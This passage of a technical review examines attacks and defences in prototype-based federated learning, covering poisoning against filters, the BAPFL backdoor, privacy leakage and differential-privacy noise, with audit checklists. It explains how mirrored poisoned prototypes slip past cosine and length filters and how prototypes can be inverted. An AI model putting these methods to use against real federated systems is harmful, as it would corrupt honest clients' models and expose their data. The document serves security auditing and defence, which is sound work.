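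3. **Let the attackers cooperate and adapt.** They should all send the same false vector, at the greatest length the server accepts, and choose it with the filter in mind. Against a cosine threshold of 0.5, for example, they can aim for a vector just under 60° from the expected average. Against FedRFQ's filter, they can falsify a single class.
4. **Vary the attacker share for each class.** The tests should include a class with only two or three honest holders, where a few attackers can form a majority.
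5. **Repeat the attacks at several values of λ.** These should include the value that gives the best clean accuracy, a tenth of it and a hundredth of it. If a smaller λ loses little accuracy without an attack and much less under one, it is the better choice.
6. **Record what the filter rejects.** The useful figures are the shares of honest and of false prototypes that it drops, separately for each class and client. A filter that keeps rejecting the same honest client is excluding it from the system.
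7. **Repeat with different malicious clients and random seeds.** The report should give accuracy in the final round, the number of honest clients that do worse than alone, and the results for the worst client and the worst class. If sharing a class leaves its honest holders worse off than training alone, they should set λ to zero for that class.

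## Testing for hidden triggers planted through prototypes

The accuracy tests in the previous section wouldn't reveal a backdoor. To find one, a tester has to add the trigger to test images and measure the attack success rate on honest clients' models.

### Why ordinary backdoors mostly fail

In an ordinary backdoor attack, a malicious client adds a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, to some of its training images and gives them the target label. The attack needs both steps. *DoBlock* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested them separately and together under FedAvg on the Digits collections. Attack success was 99.39% with both, 10.23% with false labels alone, 1.39% with triggers alone and 0.88% with neither.

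Honest clients never train on the triggered images. When clients share weights, the attack can still work because honest clients download a model that already links the trigger to the label. A prototype carries much less information. If the malicious client's training succeeds, the triggered 2s that it labels as 7s get features like those of ordinary 7s. Its prototype for 7 then looks normal and contains almost nothing about the trigger.

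Zeng and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on MNIST with shared weights and with prototypes. The attack's success rate stayed above 80% with weights but was only about 10% to 20% with prototypes. They attribute the lower rate to two things. Poisoned prototypes don't reach an honest client's decision head, and some honest clients have no samples of the target class, so their heads have never learned to predict it. When they gave every client samples of the target class, the success rate rose at every proportion of malicious clients.

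The resistance is only partial. In the main tests on FedProto, the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which gives each malicious client a different piece of the trigger, had a success rate of 38.52% on MNIST with 10% malicious clients and 56.40% with 40%. On CIFAR-10 its success rate never exceeded 13.59%, which is close to what ordinary mistakes would produce. Clients there classified about 66% of clean images correctly and held five classes on average, so if their errors were spread evenly over the four wrong classes, about 8% of images would get any particular wrong label without an attack.

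Keeping the decision head private doesn't always stop a backdoor. *Secure yet fragile*, a study of federated learning on medical images, tested backdoors against FedPer, which shares only the extractors. Attack success was 0% on abdominal scans, but FedPer remained highly vulnerable on images of kidney cells. Unlike a FedProto client, which keeps its own extractor, a FedPer client downloads one that the attacker helped train.

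### How BAPFL works

Zeng and colleagues designed BAPFL to get around both obstacles. Its poisoned prototypes are meant to separate clean images of a class from triggered ones, and its learned triggers are meant to move the triggered images into the target class.

Suppose the attacker wants 4s with a trigger to pass for 5s. A malicious client adds the trigger to its 4s, picks the ones whose features are furthest from the global prototype for 4, and averages their features to get a trigger prototype. It then reflects the trigger prototype across the line from the origin through the global prototype, and sends the result as its prototype for 4.

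If the global prototype is (4, 0) and the trigger prototype is (3, 2), the nearest point on the line is (3, 0) and the mirror image is (3, −2). With an attacker share of 0.1 and honest clients that all send (4, 0), the server's new average is (3.9, −0.2). The distance from the global prototype to the trigger prototype grows from 2.24 to 2.38. Honest clients then train their clean 4s toward the new average. Over many rounds, the clean 4s should drift away from the triggered ones, until honest models no longer classify a triggered 4 as a 4.

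This doesn't determine which class the model picks instead, so the malicious clients adjust the trigger. They want their own model to assign triggered images to the target class and place the images' features near that class's global prototype, while the change to each image stays hard to notice. They learn a separate trigger for each target class. A client that has no 5s may still have 7s, and the trigger for 7 can work on that client.

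With only ten classes, an attacker could prepare ten triggers without knowing which classes each honest client holds. It would still have to guess which trigger to use on a given client's inputs.

### The mirror image and existing filters

The mirror image has the same length as the trigger prototype and makes the same angle with the global prototype. In the example, both vectors have length 3.61 and a cosine similarity of 0.83 to the global prototype, (4, 0). Zeng and colleagues didn't test BAPFL against the filters from the previous section, but the geometry suggests how it would perform against them.

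A length check would not detect the attack if the trigger prototype has a normal length. PPFPL, the system of Zhang and colleagues, requires unit-length vectors, but the attacker could scale the trigger prototype to length 1 before reflecting it, and the reflected prototype would also have length 1.

PPFPL's cosine filter would probably do little more. Suppose four honest clients send (1, 0) and one malicious client sends (0.83, −0.55), the scaled mirror image. The average is (0.97, −0.11). The malicious vector has a similarity of 0.89 to this average and the honest ones have 0.99, so all five pass even at a threshold of 0.5. Weighting by similarity only lowers the attacker's influence from 20% to about 18%.

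A filter based on distance is more likely to catch the poisoned vector. This mirror image is as far from the global prototype as the trigger prototype is, 2.24 in the example, so it stands out if all the honest prototypes for 4 lie within 1 of the global one. But if label skew spreads the honest prototypes that far, the poisoned vector looks like a submission from an honest client with unusual 4s.

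Where honest extractors never produce negative values, a server may be able to test for triggers with less computation by checking the signs of the entries. Reflection produces a negative entry wherever the trigger strongly activates a feature that the class hardly uses, such as the −2 in (3, −2). A server that rejects negative entries would force the attacker to replace them with zeros. Here (3, −2) would become (3, 0), which doesn't push the average sideways. With longer vectors some of the push would remain, so this check also needs an experiment.

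### Attack success on FedProto

Zeng and colleagues used 20 clients, each with five classes on average and about 100 samples per class. They trained for 200 rounds at λ = 1 and averaged the results over ten repeats. The table shows attack success on honest clients' models, and the column headings give the percentage of malicious clients. Model replacement magnifies a malicious client's update so that it dominates the average. The third row combines DBA's triggers with BAPFL's poisoned prototypes.

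| Attack | MNIST, 10% | MNIST, 40% | FEMNIST, 10% | FEMNIST, 40% | CIFAR-10, 10% | CIFAR-10, 40% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model replacement | 13.29% | 50.99% | 13.68% | 28.52% | 11.32% | 13.81% |
| DBA | 38.52% | 56.40% | 11.71% | 41.67% | 10.25% | 13.59% |
| DBA with poisoned prototypes | 62.15% | 75.64% | 60.25% | 73.58% | 45.64% | 50.69% |
| BAPFL | 87.14% | 91.08% | 87.39% | 89.23% | 77.38% | 82.00% |

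BAPFL also reached at least 75% when Zeng and colleagues varied the number of classes per client on MNIST, the number of samples per class on FEMNIST and the differences between clients on CIFAR-10.

On MNIST and FEMNIST, clean accuracy was about the same under all the attacks. On CIFAR-10 with 10% malicious clients, it was 62.38% under BAPFL and about 66% under the older attacks. There is no attack-free run for comparison, so the loss of accuracy is uncertain, and on CIFAR-10 it may be large enough for clients to notice.

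FedPCL, the contrastive system in which the server passes on every client's prototypes, was also vulnerable. On Office Caltech, the attack's success rate rose from 72.91% with 10% malicious clients to 81.82% with 40%. But FedPCL's clean accuracy there was about 49%, so it mislabeled about half of the images even without a trigger, and some of those errors would count as attack successes.

The success rates on FedProto depend on which images are counted. The attacker wanted triggered images of class $y$ to be classified as $9-y$, so a 2 should become a 7. If a client holds five random digits including 2, the chance that it also holds 7 is only 4 in 9. If the client's head never predicts missing classes, which is Zeng and colleagues' second reason for the resistance, the attack could succeed on at most about 44% of triggered images. BAPFL's 87% and even DBA's 56% exceed this limit. Either the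 reported rates exclude images whose target class the client lacks, which would more than double them, or the clients can predict classes they have never trained on. Zeng and colleagues don't explain which.

The comparison with older attacks also favours BAPFL, because its triggers adapt to the system under attack, while model replacement and DBA were designed to change shared weights. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) show how much tuning can matter in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*. In 875 federated runs with shared weights, they compared DBA's split trigger with a complete trigger used by the same malicious clients. On small networks, the split trigger trailed by up to 56.1 points, but the gap disappeared when the amount of local training was chosen separately for each attack. BAPFL leads the older attacks in the table by 35 to 74 points, so tuning the older attacks could close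 part of that gap.

### Whether the geometry explains the success

Zeng and colleagues offer a proof that the mirrored vector moves the global prototype further from the trigger prototype, but they assert this step without deriving it, and it isn't always true.

Suppose all honest clients send the current global prototype, and the attacker share is $s$. Split the offset between the global and trigger prototypes into a part $u$ along the line through the global prototype and a part $v$ at right angles to it. The mirror image has the same $u$ and the opposite $v$. After the server averages, the two parts of the offset are $(1-s)u$ and $(1+s)v$. The sideways part has grown, but the part along the line has shrunk. The distance increases only if

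$$(2+s)\,v^2 > (2-s)\,u^2$$

In the earlier example, $u=1$ and $v=2$, so the condition holds for any share. If the trigger prototype is (1, 1) instead, $u=3$ and $v=1$. With a share of 0.1, the left side is 2.1 and the right side is 17.1, so the condition fails. The mirror image is (1, −1), and the new global prototype is (3.7, −0.1). The poisoning therefore reduces the global prototype's distance to the trigger prototype from 3.16 to 2.92.

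For a small share, the condition roughly requires the trigger to change the features more sideways than along the line. A change in a random direction would nearly always meet it, because a vector of 50 numbers has 49 sideways directions, but triggers aren't random. A patch that hides part of a digit could weaken the features typical of its class and mostly shorten the vector, as in the counterexample. Angles favour the attacker more, because the angle between the two prototypes grows whenever it starts between 0° and 90°. Even in the counterexample, it grows from 45° to 46.5°. The argument therefore works better for systems that compare directions than for FedProto, which uses Euclidean distance.

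A growing distance also explains the measurements poorly. Zeng and colleagues compared the mirror image with two simpler choices: the opposite of the trigger prototype, and its reflection through the global prototype itself. The table shows these choices for the trigger prototype (3, 2) and a share of 0.1, where the distance starts at 2.24. The last two columns give the success rates they measured with 10% malicious clients.

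| Poisoned prototype | Vector | Cosine with (4, 0) | New distance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mirror image across the line | (3, −2) | 0.83 | 2.38 | 87.14% | 77.38% |
| Opposite | (−3, −2) | −0.83 | 2.22 | 87.10% | 73.04% |
| Reflection through the global prototype | (5, −2) | 0.93 | 2.46 | 77.18% | 72.86% |

Reflection through the global prototype always multiplies the distance by $1+s$, at least as much as the mirror image does, but it was the least successful on both datasets. The opposite vector slightly reduces the distance in this example, yet it did as well as the mirror image on MNIST. The mirror image's main advantage may be that it is harder to filter out, since a cosine filter would easily catch the opposite vector.

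The proof makes two more assumptions that may not hold. One is that clients classify by the nearest global prototype. But Zeng and colleagues attribute the resistance to ordinary backdoors to the decision head, which the nearest-prototype rule doesn't use. If clients predict with the head, the proof doesn't apply. Zeng and colleagues don't state which rule produced their results.

It also assumes that a triggered image has about the same features on an honest client as on the attacker's, and that these features stay fixed while the clean features move. But each client in FedProto has its own extractor, so the features may differ. A triggered 4 shares most of its pixels with a clean 4, so training that moves an honest client's clean 4s will probably move its triggered 4s in the same direction, and the gap between them may barely widen.

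### Backdoor or adversarial input

BAPFL's learned triggers could work without any poisoning, as adversarial inputs do. An adversarial input is an image with small changes chosen to make an honestly trained model misclassify it. An attacker can often find such changes with its own model and use them against someone else's, because similar models tend to make similar mistakes. BAPFL's malicious clients adjust their triggers on their own models in much the same way. In the tests on each dataset, all clients used the same architecture and trained toward the same global prototypes, which should make a trigger learned on one client's model more likely to work on another's.

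The distinction affects which defence can help. If poisoned prototypes cause the misclassification, the server can filter them or the clients can lower λ. If honest models would misclassify the images anyway, neither measure will stop the attack, and clients need models that withstand adversarial inputs. *Secure yet fragile* also distinguishes, for medical systems, between inputs that fool a model when it is used and poisoning that changes the model during training.

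Zeng and colleagues conclude that both parts of BAPFL, the poisoned prototypes and the learned triggers, are essential. Their ablation, which removes parts of the attack to measure what each contributes, supports this only for the learned triggers. With DBA's triggers and 10% malicious clients, poisoning the prototypes raised the attack's success rate by 24 percentage points on MNIST, 49 on FEMNIST and 35 on CIFAR-10. Switching to learned triggers added another 25 to 32 points. But no run combines learned triggers with unpoisoned prototypes, so the results don't show whether poisoning adds anything once the triggers are learned.

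Two other results suggest that poisoning the prototypes may add little. With learned triggers, quadrupling the number of malicious clients raised the success rate by only 2 to 5 points. Success was already near 90% on MNIST and FEMNIST, which left little room for growth, but it began at 77% on CIFAR-10. Success also hardly changed when Zeng and colleagues raised λ from 1 to 5 on MNIST, although it should depend on λ if poisoned prototypes were the main cause. A test at λ = 0 would have been the most useful, because any success there must come from the triggers alone.

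### FedPD and newer defences

*FedPD* (Tan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a defence against backdoors in prototype-based systems. According to Zeng and colleagues, the server uses cosine similarity to make its averages robust, and the system pushes the prototypes of different classes apart. These wider gaps should make it harder for a trigger to make the model mistake an image of one class for another.

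BAPFL still succeeded against FedPD on MNIST, though less often than against FedProto:

| Malicious clients | FedProto | FedPD | FedPD's clean accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 87.14% | 65.11% | 97.87% |
| 20% | 88.38% | 70.56% | 97.91% |
| 30% | 88.89% | 77.74% | 96.97% |
| 40% | 91.08% | 79.40% | 97.28% |

Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that BAPFL can bypass the defence. The mirror image preserves the angle, so a cosine rule may well have let it through. But FedPD could also have removed every poisoned prototype and left only the learned triggers, which might work on 65% of images by themselves. The attack succeeded more often with more malicious clients, which suggests that some poisoning got through, since their number should hardly matter if the filter were perfect. Recording how much weight FedPD gave each malicious submission would help settle the question, as would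 testing the opposite vector, which a cosine rule ought to stop.

No published work seems to have repeated the BAPFL experiments or tested a newer defence against the attack. DoBlock, whose first author also led the work on FedPD, comes closest in design. Its clients share only a small module that adjusts an image's style, such as its brightness and contrast, and keep the local models that link features to labels private. With 40% malicious clients, attacks on DoBlock succeeded on average 0.72% of the time on Digits and 2.22% on PACS, compared with 99.39% and 100% for FedAvg. A version of Krum that averages several updates left success at 98.59% and 100%. This is good evidence that private local models block ordinary backdoors. But DoBlock doesn't share prototypes, and none of the eight attacks in its tests adapts the trigger to the victim's model, so it could still be open to adversarial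 inputs.

*ProtoGuard-SL* (2026) uses prototypes to defend vertical split learning, where organisations hold different parts of the same records. It lowered attack success from around 90% or more to between 3% and 8%. Without its consistency component, attack success was 35% to 48%. The method doesn't transfer directly to prototype-based federated learning, because the server there receives one average per class instead of features for each record. A client could check its own inputs in a similar way, by rejecting images whose features are far from every prototype. But BAPFL's triggers are designed to produce features near the target's prototype, so that check might accept them.

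*SABRE-FL* deals with learned triggers that are hard for people to see, as BAPFL's are meant to be. Its clients share short learned prompts for a large image-and-text model, and the defense filters out poisoned prompt updates. A similar filter could be tried on prototypes, but *SABRE-FL* provides no evidence that it would work.

### Controls for a backdoor test

An auditor's main task is to separate the effect of poisoned prototypes from the effect of the triggers. Six runs can do this, all with the same honest clients, data and starting weights:

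| Honest clients' training | Trigger on test images | What the success rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Alone (λ = 0) | None | Ordinary errors that match the target |
| Alone (λ = 0) | Fixed | Effect of covering part of the image |
| Alone (λ = 0) | Learned | Adversarial inputs |
| With honest prototypes | Learned | Adversarial inputs when clients share |
| With poisoned prototypes | Fixed | Poisoning with an ordinary trigger |
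| With poisoned prototypes | Learned | The full attack |

In the fourth run, the malicious clients learn triggers as before but submit honest prototypes. Suppose learned triggers succeed on 70% of images when clients train alone, 79% when they share honest prototypes and 87% under the full attack. Poisoning would account for 8 points of the increase, and even a filter that removed every poisoned prototype would leave success at 79%. Sharing honest prototypes would account for the other 9 points, perhaps because common targets make the clients' models more alike. The attacker should spend the same effort learning triggers in each run, since triggers adapted to one system may do worse on another.

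The count should leave out images that already belong to the target class. The auditor should report results separately for clients that hold the target class and clients that don't. For both groups, it helps to report the share of triggered images that still get their correct label, as Tan, Li and colleagues do. If an attacker wants a 7 but the trigger turns a 2 into a 3 on a client without 7s, the attack counts as a failure, but the client's answer is still wrong. If the system can predict with either the head or the nearest prototype, the auditor should test both.

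The older attacks also need a fair test. Lian and colleagues recommend comparing a split trigger with a complete one used by the same number of malicious clients, since most of DBA's reported advantage came from having more attackers. They also found that DBA's usual layout, with all the pieces close together, was a poor choice. On CIFAR-10 and two other image sets, placing the pieces in the four corners of the image beat the complete trigger by up to 18.5 points after 100 rounds without an attack. Their experiments shared weights, so the best layout for a prototype system may differ. Split-trigger attacks in their experiments often either worked or failed completely, so the auditor should report the result of each repeat as well as the mean.

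To test a filter, the auditor should have the malicious clients submit the mirror image, the opposite vector and the reflection through the global prototype in separate runs. The auditor should record each vector's length, its similarity to the average, any negative entries and the weight the server gave it. As in the accuracy tests, one run should target a class that few honest clients have data for. BAPFL's tests had about ten clients per class, so two malicious clients out of 20 usually had about a tenth of the weight.

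Finally, the auditor should remove the malicious clients and let the others train for another 100 rounds. Zeng and colleagues list persistence among the attacker's goals but don't report such a test, and 12 of the 19 multi-client backdoor studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed don't include one either. In a prototype system, the server stops including the poisoned vectors as soon as the attackers leave, but the honest clients' extractors may take longer to recover. The auditor should keep the triggers fixed and measure attack success and clean accuracy at several points, such as after 25, 50 and 100 rounds. If attack success falls toward its level in the run with honest prototypes, the poisoning contributed to that success and its effects wear off.

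## Checking what shared prototypes reveal about client data

Tan and colleagues argue that FedProto protects privacy for two reasons. A prototype is an average of feature vectors, which they say is irreversible, and an attacker can't reconstruct raw data from a prototype without access to the client's local model. They infer both points from the method's design rather than from an attempted attack.

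The first argument gets weaker as a class gets smaller. Nobody can recover 100 vectors from their mean, but if a hospital has one scan of a rare disease, its prototype for the disease is that scan's feature vector.

Repeated sending can also undo the averaging. Suppose a client has a frozen extractor and adds one sample to a class between two rounds. A server that knows the counts can subtract the old total from the new one:

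$$f(x) = (n+1)\,P_{\text{new}} - n\,P_{\text{old}}$$

If ten samples average (2, 0) and adding one more changes the average to (2.1, 0.2), the new sample's feature vector is (3.1, 2.2). In ordinary FedProto the extractor also changes every round, which makes this calculation less accurate.

The second argument depends on who the attacker is. FedProto's server never receives a client's model, but the servers of FedProc, FPL and other systems that share weights do. If clients use a public pretrained network and keep most of it frozen, anyone can download most of the extractor. A malicious client might also use its own extractor in place of another client's, since both train toward the same global prototypes.

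### Class labels and counts

The server must know which class each prototype belongs to, so every client reveals which classes it holds. A hospital that sends a prototype for a disease reveals that it has treated that disease. An attacker planning a backdoor can also use this list of classes to choose targets. If clients send sample counts too, the server learns the class proportions. For example, a client that sends counts of 60, 30 and 10 reveals that 60% of its samples belong to the first class. If the server takes an unweighted mean of the prototypes, clients don't need to send counts, but they still reveal which classes they hold.

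Other clients see only the global prototypes, but these do little to hide the local ones when few clients have examples of a class. If only one client has them, the global prototype is the same as that client's local prototype, and every client that downloads it can see it. If two clients have them and their prototypes are weighted equally, each can calculate the other's prototype. For example, a client that sent (4, 0) and received (3, 1) knows that the other sent (2, 2).

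Sharing weights also reveals labels, though less directly. *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (Zhu, Huang and Xie, 2024) explains how an attacker can read a label from a gradient. For one sample, the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the score of class $c$ is $p_c - 1$ if $c$ is the true class and $p_c$ otherwise, so only the true class has a negative gradient. The paper also describes methods that estimate a client's label counts after several local training steps.

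### Attempts to reconstruct the data

FedProto's design responds partly to gradient inversion, where attackers reconstruct training images from shared gradients. Zhu and colleagues tested nine privacy attacks on systems that share weights. Many produced good images from the gradient of a single image but did poorly when clients trained on batches for several steps. The best attack required adding two layers to the model, which made training much worse. Toor and Hellander (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, also point to growing evidence that such attacks work in fewer situations than early demonstrations implied. Since attacks on shared weights can also fail, a failed attempt to recover images from prototypes doesn't show that prototypes are safer.

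To attack a prototype $P$, an attacker can search for an input whose features match it:

$$\hat x = \arg\min_x \|f(x) - P\|^2$$

Reconstructing an input from a prototype requires the extractor $f$ or a good substitute. Even if the input's features match the prototype exactly, the result is only one input with average features, and it needn't resemble any of the client's samples.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing and Improving Federated Learning with Non-IID Data and Client Dropout*, tried three inversion methods on CIFAR-10 prototypes. Their attacker follows the protocol but tries to infer private data from the prototypes it receives. The system also shares weights, so the server and all the clients have a feature extractor. None of the reconstructed images was recognisable. Xu and colleagues suggest that short feature vectors contain little information, that averaging hides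 individual images, and that the network's many nonlinear layers are hard to invert. Most of their experiments gave each client about 500 images per class, so averaging may account for much of this protection. Testing prototypes made from a single image would have shown how much. They present the results only as pictures, without error figures.

Salami, Buzzega and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Class-Incremental Learning with Hierarchical Generative Prototypes*, tested a richer summary against two attacks. Their clients send the mean and variance of each feature, from which the server can draw artificial feature vectors. In the first attack, the attacker had the trained model and a real training image, and trained a network to produce an image with the same features. At best, the result hinted at the class. In the second, an attacker with access to the server adjusted random noise until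 its features matched an artificial vector, and got a shapeless picture. The second failure is weak evidence of privacy, because the artificial vector didn't come from a real image that the attacker could have recovered.

Attacks worked better on network traffic. *PROTEAN* (Chennoufi, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents an intrusion-detection system in which organisations share both model weights and prototypes of cyberattack types. The attacker controls the server, follows the protocol, and has each client's full local model and prototypes. Chennoufi and colleagues searched for matching inputs using the formula above and compared them with the client's true average record for each class. The mean squared error was 74 on industrial traffic and 67 on 5G traffic, compared with 1,113 and 1,380 for random guesses.

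The attacker therefore recovered class-level profiles quite accurately. Chennoufi and colleagues conclude that the attack can't recover individual records. This is plausible for large classes, but they compared the results only with class averages, not with individual records. For a class with one record, the profile and the record are the same. Traffic data may also be easier to invert than images, because a traffic record typically has a few dozen values, fewer than the 128 units in PROTEAN's last hidden layer, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

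A more recent attack targets FedProto itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Noise-Induced Prototype Degradation for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning*, assume that a server or an eavesdropper sees the uploaded prototypes and optimises artificial inputs to match them. On Office Caltech, the inputs matched the prototypes with a cosine similarity of 0.9999 and were all classified correctly. However, FedProto's clients already send the class labels, and matching features is not the same as recovering the original image.

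For a one-sample prototype, the closest evidence comes from *federated inference*, where organisations share features of single inputs to make joint predictions. *Enabling Federated Inference via Unsupervised Consensus Embedding* (2026) reports attempts to reconstruct CIFAR-10 images from such features. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, stayed below 0.17, and the typical pixel error was 0.20 to 0.23. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, replacing every image with the dataset's average colour would give an error of about 0.25, so the attempts recovered very little.

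*ARES* (2026) describes an attack that may be stronger. It extracts a hidden layer's activations from shared gradients, then reconstructs the training sample from them. The attack relies on images, text and sound having sparse representations, in which a few nonzero numbers describe them well. A prototype made from one sample is that sample's activations, so an attacker who has it could skip the first step. Because ARES attacks gradients, it doesn't show that the reconstruction would work on a prototype from a deep layer, but it is a good candidate for an audit.

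### Recognising a known sample

Membership inference is an attack that tries to determine whether a client used a record the attacker already has. An attacker who can tell that a patient's scan is in a hospital's cancer class learns the diagnosis without reconstructing any data. The simplest form of the attack measures the distance from the record's features to the prototype.

Members of the class lie slightly closer because they helped determine the mean. If a feature has variance $\sigma^2$ within the class, the expected squared distances from the mean of $n$ samples are

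$$\text{member: } \sigma^2\Big(1-\frac1n\Big) \qquad\quad \text{non-member: } \sigma^2\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)$$

With ten samples these are 0.9σ² and 1.1σ², and with 100 they are 0.99σ² and 1.01σ². The difference is small for one feature, but an attacker can look for it across hundreds of features in a vector.

Salami and colleagues gave an attacker the mean and variance for a class, plus feature vectors of that class from several clients, and tested whether the attacker could tell which vectors belonged to the target client. They measured success with AUROC, the chance that the attacker ranks a random vector from the target client above a random one from another client, where 0.5 is guessing. AUROC was 0.76 to 0.85 on a set of difficult photographs with about 15 samples per prototype, and 0.54 to 0.56 on satellite images with about 160. The datasets differ in other ways, so the number of samples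 may not explain the whole gap.

With the defence in place and 15 samples, an attacker allowed to wrongly label 1% of non-members as members correctly identified 22% to 30% of the members, whereas guessing would find 1%. With 160 samples, the attacker found about 3%. Salami and colleagues consider the defence effective even with 15 samples, because the attacker missed at least 70% of members, but a leak of that size would be serious for medical records.

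### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single sample from a client's messages. For any two datasets that differ in one sample, the probability of any set of outputs under one dataset must be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its probability under the other, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and at ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7.

To meet this requirement, a client first clips its feature vectors, shortening any that are longer than $R$ to length $R$. Replacing one sample $x$ with another sample $x'$ of the same class then changes the mean by

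$$\Big\|\frac{f(x') - f(x)}{n}\Big\| \le \frac{\|f(x')\| + \|f(x)\|}{n} \le \frac{2R}{n}$$

The client adds random Gaussian noise to each number in the prototype, with a standard deviation proportional to this bound. For one round at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, four times the bound is enough. Over $T$ rounds, the noise has to grow with $\sqrt T$. The table gives the amounts for a prototype of 50 numbers, whose own length is at most $R$:

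| Samples in the class | Largest change from one sample | Noise per number, one round | Typical length of the noise, one round | Typical length, 100 rounds |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.2R | 0.8R | 5.7R | 57R |
| 100 | 0.02R | 0.08R | 0.57R | 5.7R |

The bottom row matches FedProto's MNIST experiment, which ran for 100 rounds. At ε = 1, the noise would be over five times the prototype's maximum length, $R$. Averaging over six equally weighted holders would reduce it to about $2.3R$. A client can reduce the noise by choosing a smaller $R$, but this also shortens more of its feature vectors and can erase real differences between samples.

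Wang and colleagues found that adding noise at ε = 1 weakened attacks on FedProto, cutting the share of reconstructed inputs in the right class from 100% to about 20% and membership AUROC from 0.67 to 0.51. But noise that stops an attacker from recognising a prototype's class also makes the prototype a poor training target. FedProto still reached 90.82% accuracy on Office Caltech with this noise, perhaps because clients used a large pretrained network. The main comparison includes neither noise-free prototypes nor clients that train alone, so it doesn't show whether the noisy prototypes helped.

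Their own system, VPDR, adds less noise to the features that best separate the classes and more to the rest. It uses a tenth of ε to choose those features, since the choice depends on private data. It also trains clients to produce feature vectors with lengths close to $R$, so that clipping distorts them less. With VPDR, FedProto's accuracy rose to 93.36%. On CIFAR-10 split among 20 clients, VPDR raised accuracy from 42.76% to 44.14% at α = 0.1. At α = 1, accuracy was about 90% with either method. Label skew is more severe at α = 0.1, which leaves more classes with only a few samples, and these classes need the most noise.

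PROTEAN also adds Gaussian noise, which increased the reconstruction error and barely affected detection. But Chennoufi and colleagues don't state a clipping length or ε, so readers can't tell how much privacy the noise guarantees. Even a correct guarantee for individual samples wouldn't hide which classes a client sends prototypes for.

### Encryption and inspection

Encryption can hide individual prototypes from the server without adding noise. In secure aggregation, for example, each pair of clients agrees on a random vector that one adds to its submission and the other subtracts. The random vectors cancel in the sum, so the server can recover only the total. If every client sends $n_{k,c}P_{k,c}$ and $n_{k,c}$ for all classes, with zeros for those it lacks, the server can divide one total by the other to get the weighted average. Sending zeros hides which clients hold each class and doesn't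 change either total.

The server also can no longer look for poisoned prototypes. If it receives only the average (0, 4), it can't tell that nine clients sent (4, 0) and one sent (−36, 40). It can't check lengths, compare clients, take a median, detect false sample counts or record which client keeps sending unusual vectors.

PPFPL can still check the lengths and similarities of encrypted prototypes, but its two servers could decrypt everything if they worked together. Other filters, such as the median or Krum, are harder to add because they compare values, and PPFPL's encryption directly supports only addition and multiplication. Xu and colleagues suggest shuffling submissions to hide which client sent each one. The server could still filter individual vectors, but it couldn't link them to a client across rounds, and a prototype made from a single sample would still be exposed.

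Noise also interferes with filtering. In the table, the noise added in one round can increase the length of an honest prototype from ten samples to about $6R$. If the server raises its length limit to $6R$ to accept that prototype, an attacker with a share of 0.1 can shift the global prototype by up to $0.7R$ instead of $0.2R$.

Encryption also doesn't protect the result, because clients need to read the global prototypes.

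### Checks before sending a prototype

1. **Decide whether the label is sensitive.** If holding a class is itself a secret, the client should leave the class out, merge it with a broader one or use secure aggregation.
2. **Set a minimum sample count.** The membership results support a minimum of about 100 better than one of ten, although they don't establish an exact threshold. The client should count people rather than images, because the average of 100 scans of one patient still describes one patient. The same minimum should apply to each cluster if the client sends several prototypes per class.
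3. **Limit the influence of outliers.** If 99 samples have the feature vector (1, 0) and one has (0, 300), the mean is (0.99, 3), which mostly reflects the one. Clipping prevents this even if the client adds no noise.
4. **Check what changed since the last round.** With a frozen extractor, the client should wait until it has added or removed many samples before it sends a new average.
5. **Require enough holders.** The server should withhold a global prototype with fewer than three holders, and require more if some of them might pool what they know.
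6. **Attack the prototypes first.** The tester should have the extractor, even if a real attacker might not. The tests should include one-sample prototypes, to show that the attack can succeed at all, and should compare each result with individual records as well as the class average. A membership test needs samples of the same class that the client didn't use.
7. **Check the noise and its cost.** The client should record $R$, $n$, ε, δ and the number of rounds, and compare its accuracy with training alone.
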